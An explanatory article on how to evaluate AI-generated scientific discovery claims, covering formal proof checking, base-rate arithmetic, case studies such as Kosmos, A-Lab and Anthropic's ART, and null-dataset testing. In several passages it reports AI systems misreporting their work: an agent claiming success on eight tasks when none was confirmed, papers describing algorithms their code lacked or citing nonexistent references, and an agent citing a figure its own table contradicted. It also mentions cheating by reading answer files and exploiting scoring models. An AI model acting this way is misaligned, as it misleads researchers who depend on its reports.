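# Evaluating AI claims of discovery where no ground truth can be checked

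## Why a discovery claim can be hard to check, and why rare discoveries make errors costly

A discovery claim is a statement, presented as new, about how some part of the world is or works. Examples include "This compound blocks that enzyme" and a newly announced theorem. Ideally, we would compare such a claim with the ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of whoever or whatever made the claim. Most tests of AI models work this way, using answers that somebody already knows. A new discovery has no known answer to compare it with, so people deciding whether to believe it must rely on other checks, some of them much weaker.

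AI has made an old problem larger. Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as code and databases, and they can propose hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, describe checking as the new bottleneck of science. They also observe that in drug research and materials science the word "discovery" often refers to proposing a promising candidate, before anyone has shown that it works.

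Human science has examples of the harm that unchecked claims can do. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams claimed to have confirmed the gravitational redshift, the stretching of light by gravity that general relativity predicts. The effect is real, but his measurements and assumptions were both flawed, and critics used the episode against Einstein for decades. After a later claim about arsenic-based life, other laboratories spent years trying and failing to replicate it.

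### Degrees of checkability

Computers can settle some claims today, and the best examples are in mathematics. A mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program at Lean's core then checks every step. In autumn 2026 the company Axiom did this for the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups (groups describe symmetry mathematically).

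This is about as settled as a discovery claim gets, but Lean checks only that the proof proves the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the classification. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

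In an example from the same post, two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the equation holds when a, b and c are all 0. The statement is therefore false, though it still compiles. A proof of it would not compile, which is presumably why Xena presents Axiom's proof as the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. A botched definition would probably have made the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than intended.

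Readers can also be wrong about which result a machine has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

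A written proof can also differ from its formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean version and concluded that the two do not correspond. A compiled proof of a correctly stated theorem establishes the theorem even if its argument differs from the written one, so such a mismatch is a reason to distrust the manuscript but not, by itself, to doubt the result. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript to be technically correct but complained that they had so far learned very little from it.

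Nothing quite like Lean exists outside mathematics. Cornelio and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an agreed set of axioms in the natural sciences, where quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not even consistent with each other. Some researchers have built systems that test a candidate formula against a stated background theory, and these work for certain problems in physics. But a formula that contradicts accepted theory may be an error or a breakthrough, and checking whether it can be derived from that theory does not show which.

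For most empirical claims, the decisive check is an experiment, which may be slow or expensive. Physicists can often run a controlled experiment and get a reproducible number. Biologists rely more on manual work and on theories that yield fewer exact predictions, and clinical researchers must also deal with ethical limits and differences between patients. AI systems that predict the outcomes of clinical trials illustrate the difficulty. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, their survey of AI research systems, that the outcome does not exist when the system makes its prediction, and that the prediction is meant to inform the trial. Developers respond by making the system show its reasons. A reviewer can then confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the inference is not obviously fallacious, but the prediction may still be wrong.

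Some claims can only be checked after events that more funding can't speed up. Suppose an AI system reports that a drug taken at fifty halves the risk of dementia at eighty. A trial that started tomorrow would still take thirty years, and doctors and patients would have to decide whether to use the drug long before it ended.

For some claims, no decisive check is in sight. Chemists may show that a chain of reactions could have produced the first living cells, but nobody can currently describe an observation that would establish that life on Earth began that way. Claims that can't be checked now may become checkable later. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and detectors first registered one in 2015.

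While the decisive check is unavailable, people rely on whatever other checks they have. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and whether an AI system could pass without being right. From strongest to weakest, they are formal proof checkers, executable tests, physical instruments and simulators, citations to sources, learned scoring models, the judgment of human experts, weak signals such as agreement between agents, and a model's opinion of its own work. Placing scoring models above human experts is debatable, because an AI system can learn to exploit a scoring model, as Ding and colleagues stress, and in many fields an expert's judgment would be preferable.

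### What tests of AI scientists certify

Ding and colleagues surveyed the papers behind 24 AI research systems, most of them built for computational research. They examined what they call the verification gap, the distance between what these systems produce and what an outsider can check. The developers of 20 systems had released their code, but only 9 had released the random seeds or execution logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Only 9 reported any method for checking that a result was new.

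Nine of the systems worked in a closed loop, using each result to choose the next step. Only one of these, a materials platform called CAMEO, used an outside measurement to steer the loop, and it dates from 2020, before agents built on language models. The counts are rough because one person did the coding, and a second, who re-coded ten systems from their abstracts alone, agreed with the first on novelty checks only 60% of the time. They agreed 90% of the time on released materials, the category that shows the contrast between code and logs.

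Testers usually measure whether such systems can make discoveries by asking them to rediscover known findings. A tester picks a finding from a recent paper, preferably one published after the model's training data ends, hides the paper, and scores whether the system reaches the same finding. In ResearchClawBench, one such test, the best agents in the survey passed only about 20% of the time and failed most often on the scientific core of the hidden paper.

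A later system that passed 95% of the time would have shown that it can reach findings people had already reached. That would be real evidence of ability, but it would not certify any new hypothesis, because a new hypothesis has no hidden paper to match. Ding and colleagues explain that other tests have the same limit. Checking a hypothesis against data works only if the data exist. Popper, a system that designs and runs statistical tests meant to refute a hypothesis, works only if such a test can be run now.

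Rediscovery tests also differ from open research in that every question has a finding to recover, because the tester chose it for that reason. In open research, many questions have no such finding, because the compound has no effect or the two variables are unrelated. A system that always reports a confident finding could therefore do well on the test and then report false ones in open research.

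### Base rates and the worth of a passed test

How much this matters depends on the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that are true before anyone considers the evidence on a particular claim. The test's power is the share of true claims it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of false claims it accepts.

As an illustration, an AI system might propose 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. A test with a power of 0.6 accepts 6 of the 10 true hypotheses. If its false positive rate is 0.1, it also accepts 99 of the 990 false ones. Of the 105 accepted hypotheses, 99 (94%) are therefore false.

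That last figure is the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. People confuse it with the false positive rate very easily, and here one is 94% while the other is 10%. The false positive rate starts from the false claims and asks how many get through. Someone who holds an accepted claim needs to know the reverse, how many of the claims that got through are false, and the answer depends on the base rate. With b for the base rate, p for power and f for the false positive rate, the formula is:

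false discovery rate = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + pb]

Overall accuracy is no guide either. The test in the example classifies 897 of the 1,000 hypotheses correctly, but rejecting every hypothesis without examining it would classify 990 correctly.

What would help? Raising the power to a perfect 1 adds four true claims and leaves the 99 false ones in place, so 91% of acceptances are still false. Lowering the false positive rate does far more. At 0.001 the test accepts about one false claim along with the 6 true ones, and the false discovery rate drops to about 14%. The same calculation for other base rates, with power held at 0.6, gives these shares of false claims among those accepted:

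| Base rate | False positive rate 0.1 | False positive rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 62% |
| 1% | 94% | 14% |
| 10% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 14% | 0.2% |

A test that works well in a field where half of all hypotheses are true is therefore nearly useless in a field where only 1% are. If following up an accepted claim costs $100,000, the looser test in the 1% case leads to $10.5 million of follow-up work for 6 true discoveries, or $1.75 million each. With the stricter test, follow-up costs about $117,000 per true discovery.

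Generating more hypotheses can raise the share of accepted claims that are false. If a system proposes 10,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000, and the extra 9,000 are all false, the looser test still accepts 6 true claims but now accepts 999 false ones as well. Statisticians have therefore developed procedures that keep the false discovery rate below a chosen limit across many claims. Some of these procedures use measures of evidence called e-values.

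The same calculation is shorter with odds, which is useful when the evidence is something other than a pass or a fail. The base rate of 10 true claims to 990 false ones gives prior odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a pass on the looser test, it is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 6 to 99, which matches the earlier count of 6 true and 99 false claims. For a pass on the stricter test, the likelihood ratio is 600, so the new odds are 600 to 99, or about 6 to 1 in favour, and about 14% of acceptances are false, as before.

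The odds form makes it easy to see how strong the evidence has to be. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 99 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks and verification confirmed none. If an agent announces success whether or not it has succeeded, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

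A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true, so about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely turn out true. In the first example, a calibrated evaluator would give each accepted claim a probability of about 6%. An evaluator who gave each one 90%, reasoning that the test wrongly passes only a tenth of false claims, would be badly overconfident. Measuring calibration directly requires known outcomes, which many discovery claims lack.

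The inputs to this arithmetic are uncertain. Nobody knows the base rate for a new kind of hypothesis from a new kind of system, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The false positive rate can also be underestimated. An agent that tests a hypothesis many times and reports only the test that came out well has a far higher false positive rate than that single test would suggest, and Ding and colleagues find that typical systems keep no record of the tests they discard. If the base rate is 1% and researchers believe the false positive rate is 0.001 when it is really 0.1, they will think about 86% of their accepted claims are true, when only about 6% are.

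## Splitting a claim into parts that can be checked

A discovery claim is often stated in a single sentence that rests on several other statements. The first step in judging the claim is to separate these statements, because people check them by different means and with very different amounts of effort.

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, offers a convenient example. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and for up to 12 hours its agents analyse the data, read papers and write up what they find. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, list among its results some statistical evidence that high blood levels of an enzyme called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle in humans. That claim splits into six parts:

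| Part | Question about the SOD2 claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the records exist, and do they measure SOD2 and scarring? | Open the files and trace their origin |
| Analysis | Does the code produce the reported association? | Rerun it, or write a fresh analysis |
| Literature | Do the cited papers exist, and do they support the sentences that cite them? | Find them and read them |
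| Interpretation | Does SOD2 reduce scarring, or does something else affect both? | Test rival explanations |
| Novelty | Had anyone found this link before? | Search the literature and ask specialists |
| Scope | Does the link hold for people unlike those in the data? | Repeat the analysis in another population |

It makes sense to start with the data, code and cited papers. These already exist, so checking them mostly takes labour, and a serious failure there can end the inquiry before anyone pays for an experiment. Checking interpretation, novelty and scope usually requires expert judgment or new data.

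### Code, scores and references

Software can do much of the early work. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes an audit that Google built for papers written by AI systems. Its principle, called Chain-of-Evidence, is that every claim in a paper must have a recorded trail of evidence that supports it.

The audit makes four checks. It reruns the submitted code and compares the resulting score with the one in the paper. It inspects the code for cheating, such as reading the file that contains the answers. It searches scholarly databases for each of the paper's references to catch citations of papers that do not exist. Finally, it uses language models to compare the paper's description of its method with the code.

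Google applied the audit to 75 papers on five problems in computer system design. It compared its own research system, Science One, with others including Sakana's AI Scientist v2 and DeepScientist. Up to 21% of a rival system's references were to papers that do not exist. Science One had no such references, the rerun confirmed all its scores, and its descriptions matched its code best. The rival systems often described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the code was a simple fixed rule.

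Google designed both the audit and the system that ranked first in it, so the ranking deserves some caution. Science One takes every reference from a database instead of the model's memory, which almost guarantees a clean result on the reference check. The faults in the other papers are still real, and other people could check for them in the same way. But looking up a reference only confirms that the cited paper exists. Someone has to read it to see whether it supports the sentence citing it, and none of the four checks tests whether an audited paper's conclusion follows from its results.

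### Where interpretation falls behind

The audit of Kosmos shows how much that omission can matter. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them by origin: data analysis, published literature, or an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted. The experts could not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to redo the analysis or find support in the literature themselves.

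They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for literature, but only 57.9% for interpretation. These percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 interpretation statements, the true rate for that category could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Even so, the overall figure is a poor guide for readers deciding whether to act on a report, because they rely mainly on the interpretation. A finding may also depend on three statements, one of each type. If errors were independent and occurred at these rates, all three would be right only about 41% of the time.

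Edison Scientific ran that audit on its own product. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested Kosmos independently, using three hypotheses it had generated in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and checked whether genes picked at random would have done as well. The random genes serve as a null model, which shows what chance alone would produce. A later section covers the more general method of testing systems on data with no effect in them.

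Kosmos had proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would show a stronger response from p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Nusrat and Nusrat found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.40), and 75.6% of 10,000 random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. The dataset had only four usable cell lines, which could hardly confirm the hypothesis or justify calling it refuted, as they do. With four points, even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twelve. For the same reason, Kosmos should not have presented the link as a finding.

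Another hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation would predict how strongly certain groups of genes responded in 16 breast cancer cell lines. OGT had a correlation of 0.23, which 34.1% of random genes matched or beat, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected that part of the hypothesis. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes reached, and they count that part as a well-supported discovery.

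That verdict may be too generous. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested the hypotheses on the same datasets Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos found CDO1 by scanning 20,000 genes, about 78 of them would reach that correlation, so it would be unsurprising that Kosmos picked one. The result's value depends on how many genes Kosmos looked at, and new cell lines would provide a much better test.

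The remaining hypothesis was that the combined activity of 12 genes predicts relapse after radiotherapy and hormone treatment for prostate cancer. In data from 248 patients, the 12-gene score put about 61% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order of relapse, where guessing would get 50%. Only 1.7% of random 12-gene sets did as well. But 37% of random sets matched the 12 genes on how steeply the risk of relapse rose with the score. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the result as ambiguous. Many genes reflect how fast tumour cells divide, so many sets of genes predict relapse to some extent. It is reasonable to conclude from the data that these 12 genes carry some information about relapse, but not that they are special.

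### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also get a reproducible result and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave coding agents a simulated light detector in ice and asked whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish muons, heavier relatives of the electron, from electrons. One good way to distinguish them is by the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one, which is larger for muons because they produce a sharper first burst of light.

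Eulig gave five agents no hint of this. Three of them calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration. With the detector 10 metres away, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons in their data, so it separated them clearly. The agents attributed this to electrons producing the sharper first burst, but muons produce it. In the same data, 37% of muon photons and 17% of electron photons arrived within the first nanosecond.

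The agents' measure was picking up the number of photons. Electron events contain far more photons, including a few very late ones that stretch the event's duration, so most of the other photons fall into its first quarter. None of the three agents made the simple calculation that would have exposed the mistake.

Eulig found this pattern, a sound result with a faulty explanation, in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two other models. In one case, Eulig had falsely told the agent that electrons have more early light, and the agent checked the data and rejected the statement. It then defended its own preferred measure by citing a spread in arrival times of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73. Correcting someone else's error is therefore weak evidence that an agent has checked its own explanation.

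Eulig proposes testing the claim under conditions just outside those the agent used. A checker writes down what the explanation implies for those conditions, then checks whether it holds. For the detector, this means testing at a greater distance. At 25 metres, the separation in the three agents' data disappeared, and in a larger pooled sample it reversed.

A failure in the adjacent regime still needs interpreting, because even the good measure barely separates the particles at 25 metres, where only about four photons per event reach the detector. In pooled data, the difference it found was in the right direction but within the margin of error. More data can make a sound measure's weak result clear, but it can't correct a measure that reverses direction.

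Two checks together flagged all seven cases. The adjacent-regime test caught the agents that had generalised too far, and Eulig caught the rest by recalculating the correct measure from each agent's data. The second check requires knowing the correct measure, so it would not help with a real discovery. Eulig also tried both checks on the same runs that had revealed the problem, all from one simulated task, so their success rate elsewhere is unknown.

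### Six properties in place of a reference answer

Some of these questions can go into a general scoring scheme. In *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a group called TruthInsight-AI gave agents a neutral research goal and the data from a published study, hid the study's conclusions, and let the agents decide what to claim. The group did this for 40 studies in ten fields. A language model then scored the evidence for each claim against 29 fixed items, without asking whether the claim matched the original paper. The items cover six properties, and the scores below are for four coding agents that all used the same underlying model:

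| Property | Question | Points scored |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Can someone else trace and verify the evidence? | 35–36 of 45 |
| Robustness | Does the conclusion survive reasonable changes to the data and analysis? | 1–2 of 15 |
| Control testing | Did the agent test competing explanations? | about 2 of 15 |
| Generalization | Does another dataset support the conclusion? | close to 0 of 10 |
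| Novelty | Does the claim add to earlier work? | 8–9 of 10 |
| Falsifiability | Could future observations narrow or overturn it? | 1–2 of 5 |

The agents documented their analyses well but barely tried to find flaws in them. They mostly left out controls and a second dataset, so a reader of an AI-written report could begin by asking about those.

The six properties describe how well an agent has supported its claim, so a false claim could still score well. But unlike rediscovery tests, they let an agent earn full credit for a null result or for a sound finding that the original paper missed. The high novelty scores are harder to trust. A language model can compare a claim with published work, but novelty may depend on how an earlier error was made or on unpublished work.

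### A-Lab and the new materials that weren't

The best-known dispute over an automated discovery began with such an error. In November 2023, a team in Berkeley, California reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded how each product scattered X-rays. Software compared the scattering pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal structure to determine whether the robots had made the target compound.

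Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues reexamined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They objected to the analysis, but did not dispute that the robots had made powders and measured them. The automated fits were often poor, and the predictions assumed that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real compounds different elements often share positions at random. The critics argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

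Misidentifying the product thus led to a false claim of novelty. A literature search would not have revealed the error, because the powder was probably not the ordered compound named in the paper, and a search for that compound would have found nothing.

The critics published their analysis in *PRX Energy* in 2024. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. That claim is narrower than the claim to have discovered 41 new materials, and it needs different evidence.

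### A contested case: repeats in viral DNA

The parts are easier to see in a dispute from 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents running its model Claude had found the system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating sequence and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

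About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. In *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang (2026) writes that one agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats beside an unusual enzyme. The agent compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case to human reviewers. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

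*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report from Anthropic by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes an enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and an array of DNA units about 200 letters long. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the array produces separate short RNA molecules when a virus of this kind infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. These observations are the strongest part of the claim, because anyone with the sequences can count the repeats and another laboratory can repeat the infection. The claim's main critic agrees that the repeats exist and says he saw them first.

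Yoon and colleagues write that these observations suggest a system in which many different RNAs direct the enzyme. CRISPR works similarly, with short RNAs that guide a cutting enzyme to its target. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission that its authors "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active". The RNAs may exist without directing anything. The resemblance to CRISPR is only in layout, but it is a reason to investigate the idea.

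**Whether it was new.** Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was not new, but claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner gene. The *New York Times* published a challenge to this claim on 27 September, which The Irish Times republished the next day as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the newspaper that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had published none of this, but they had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew of these systems.

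Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its statement about publication and Mestre's account can both be true, because a literature search can't rule out that someone made the finding without publishing it.

A separate claim is that Claude found the pattern independently. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on his team's information, though he later told CNN that he could not demonstrate this and was not accusing the company of taking his work deliberately. Outsiders would need Anthropic's training records to check. The answer would affect how much credit Claude deserves, but not whether the repeats are in the viral DNA. If Mestre's team did see the repeats independently, his account strengthens the observation but weakens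 the claim that it was new.

The credit also depends on how much people contributed. Anthropic announced that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The published result was therefore a joint effort, though the search may well have been autonomous.

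**No one had shown what ART does.** Anthropic said it had no evidence that ART edits genes and did not know what the system does for the virus. Some biologists therefore thought there was no discovery yet. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more favorable and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

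The disagreement is partly about what should count as a "discovery", which no experiment will settle. Experiments could establish whether the enzyme is active, what the short RNAs bind to and what the partner gene does. Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that Claude flagged a real and apparently unpublished DNA pattern that produces RNA during infection. A drug company that invested in ART as a gene-editing tool would be betting on the inference about RNA guidance, and on much else that nobody had tested.

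### When every part passes

Even if every part of a claim passes its own check, the inference that joins the parts may fail. One of Kosmos's better results illustrates this. Researchers had cooled mice by activating certain neurons, which protected their brains from injury, and gave Kosmos measurements of the chemicals in those brains. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones.

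Kosmos analyzed the data very well. For the 15 leading chemicals, the changes it calculated were almost identical to those in the human team's own study, which it had not seen. Earlier work also supported the analysis, having found that cells short of oxygen or warmth save energy by recycling nucleotides. Kosmos then found no strong correlation between the finished nucleotides and the raw materials for making new ones, so it ruled out new production.

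As Mitchener and colleagues point out, the data could not support that last step. The researchers had collected the brains at a single time, so the dataset contained the amount of each chemical but not how fast cells made it or used it up. The cells could have been making new nucleotides quickly while replenishing the raw materials just as fast.

Rerunning the code and rereading the papers would not have exposed this gap. It helps to write the inference down as a separate item, "no correlation, therefore no new production", and to ask what else could have produced the same measurements. This works only if the person asking knows enough biochemistry to think of the answer.

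## Measuring error rates with planted effects and null datasets

Nobody can yet mark Kosmos right or wrong on whether SOD2 protects the heart, but a tester can mark it on datasets where the tester has fixed the truth. In a null dataset, the tester has removed the effect in question, for example by shuffling, so any report of that effect is a false alarm. A planted effect is a known effect the tester has added to the data, and failing to report it counts as a miss. If the system can't distinguish these datasets from real ones, its error rates on them are a fair estimate of its error rates in real work.

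### How to run the test

Suppose the heart dataset lists each person's SOD2 level and amount of scarring. Shuffling the SOD2 levels among the people gives a null dataset, because any remaining link between SOD2 and scarring is due to chance. Popper was tested on data shuffled this way.

How the tester shuffles the data affects how difficult the null dataset is. If older people have both more SOD2 and more scarring, age alone will link the two in the real data. A plain shuffle removes that link, which makes the null dataset easier than the real one. Shuffling only among people of the same age keeps the link, so a system that mistakes it for an effect of SOD2 will raise a false alarm.

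To plant an effect, the tester can start from a null dataset and reduce the recorded scarring of people with high SOD2 by a chosen amount. Planting effects of several sizes helps, since a system may find every large effect and no small ones. Before using the files, the tester should recalculate each effect from them to confirm that it is there.

The tester then mixes these datasets with real ones, using the same file formats and instructions. The tester should write down beforehand what will count as reporting the effect, because a vague sentence could otherwise be scored as either a hit or a miss. The share of null datasets that produce a false alarm is the false positive rate, and the share of planted effects found at each size is the power at that size. If the system tests several hypotheses per dataset, the tester should count results by hypothesis.

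The people or models that evaluate the system's claims need the same test. The tester gives them the system's reports on the null and planted datasets without saying which is which. Invented false reports would be a poor substitute, because they may be easier to spot than the system's own mistakes. If the system raises a false alarm on 10% of null datasets and the evaluator accepts 20% of those reports, 2% of null datasets lead to an accepted false claim. The evaluator may also reject correct reports, which lowers power. If the system finds 80% of planted effects and the evaluator accepts 75% of the resulting reports, the combined power is 60%.

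### LIGO's fake discovery

Physicists at LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, ran a test of this kind while collecting data with the team at Virgo, a detector in Italy, in 2009 and 2010. Nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly. The analysts agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add fake signals, which those colleagues did by moving the detectors' mirrors. The number of fakes could be zero, and the answer went into a sealed envelope.

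On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded a planted signal that imitated the rising "chirp" physicists expect when two dense stars or black holes spiral together. According to LIGO, the teams knew it might be fake but treated it as real. They alerted telescopes, looked for other causes, wrote a discovery paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. They did not learn that the signal was fake until March 2011, when they opened the envelope with the answer in front of about 300 people.

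The arrangement also helped against wishful thinking. According to slides from LIGO (2017), some scientists were tempted to believe the signal would win a Nobel Prize, and others to dismiss it as a fake and get some sleep. Both groups had a reason to doubt themselves because the signal might have been fake.

Finding one planted signal is weak evidence of power, because a search that catches only 5% of signals still has a 5% chance of catching that one. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) measured power separately, by adding many simulated signals to the data and calculating what share the search found at each distance.

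The analysts measured the false alarm rate with null data made from the real recordings. A gravitational wave reaches both sites almost simultaneously, so if one site's recording is shifted by more than the travel time, any match between the sites must be due to chance. With 100 such shifts, the analysts could only show that chance matches as loud as the candidate happened less than once in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of null data.

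Five accidents in the 200,000 years were at least as loud as the candidate, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Such an accident could have appeared in any of the search's six categories, so the overall rate was about one in 7,000 years. All five accidents paired the candidate's own trace at one site with noise at the other, so they were not independent. The 200,000 years also came from only four months of noise, and shifting can't reveal a kind of noise that didn't occur in those months.

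Shifting has the same weakness as a plain shuffle of the SOD2 data, because it removes disturbances that hit both sites at the same time. The analysts had to rule those out using other instruments, such as seismometers and magnetometers.

When the testers opened the envelope, the answer inside didn't quite match the analysis, which had pointed to two black holes and the wrong part of the sky. The mismatch came from two mistakes by the testers, though anyone who trusted the envelope would have blamed the analysts. The team that added the fake signal had used old software with an outdated signal model and a sign error at one detector.

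The other mistake happened in an earlier exercise, described in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010). A fake signal arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Louisiana site, and a data-quality filter removed it from the main list of candidates. The analysts had planned to search the filtered periods as well, but the organisers revealed the fake before they had done so. The analysts thought they would probably have pursued the signal, but the exercise could no longer test this. Organisers should reveal fake signals only after every step of the analysis is finished.

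### Decoys in proteomics

Biologists who study proteins have routinely used null data for years. Their instruments break peptides (short pieces of protein) into fragments and record the fragments' masses. Software then looks for the best match in a database of known peptides. Some matches are wrong, and nobody can check them all.

The usual solution, as *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* explains, is to add decoys to the database. These are reversed or shuffled sequences that should not exist in nature, so a match to a decoy is an error. If wrong matches are as likely to land on real sequences ("targets") as on decoys, the number of decoy hits is also an estimate of the number of wrong target hits. This gives a simple formula:

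estimated false discovery rate = decoy hits ÷ target hits

If 2,000 target hits and 20 decoy hits score above some threshold, about 20 of the target hits, or 1%, are probably wrong. Researchers typically raise the threshold until the estimated error rate falls to between 1% and 5%, but they still don't know which target hits are wrong.

A tester could use the same idea for an AI system by making a null twin of every real hypothesis. In the earlier example, the test with a false positive rate of 0.1 accepted 105 of 1,000 hypotheses. It would accept about 100 of 1,000 null twins, so the estimated share of accepted hypotheses that are false is 100 ÷ 105, or 95%, close to the true 94%. This method is useful because the tester doesn't need to know the base rate.

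The estimate is reliable only if the system treats a null twin like a real false hypothesis. Proteomics researchers test their software's error control with entrapment, which means adding extra false sequences, often from a species not in the sample, without identifying them to the software. In *Improved results in proteomics*, researchers studying the bacterium *E. coli* added 19 times as many sequences from chickens and a plant, so about 95% of random matches would be to an obviously wrong species.

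*Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) found that many researchers had misread such tests. Suppose the added database is as large as the original, and the software reports 980 original peptides and 20 added ones. The 20 added peptides are errors, so at least 2% of the list is wrong. But there are probably about as many errors among the original peptides, which brings the estimate to 4%. If the software is meant to limit errors to 3%, the 2% figure can't show that it stayed within that limit.

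Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published tests and found that only 3 used a method that could show that a program keeps errors within its stated limit. They also tested three popular programs for data-independent acquisition, a newer technique, and none consistently kept errors within that limit.

### How many null datasets are enough

A system that raises no false alarm in 100 independent null datasets could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3%. If its false positive rate is f, it has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of raising no false alarm in n such datasets. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3 ÷ n.

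With the earlier example's base rate of 1% and power of 0.6, a rate of 3% would still make 83% of acceptances false. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of null datasets:

| Null datasets with no false alarm | Highest plausible false positive rate | False share of acceptances at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 94% |
| 100 | 3% | 83% |
| 300 | 1% | 62% |
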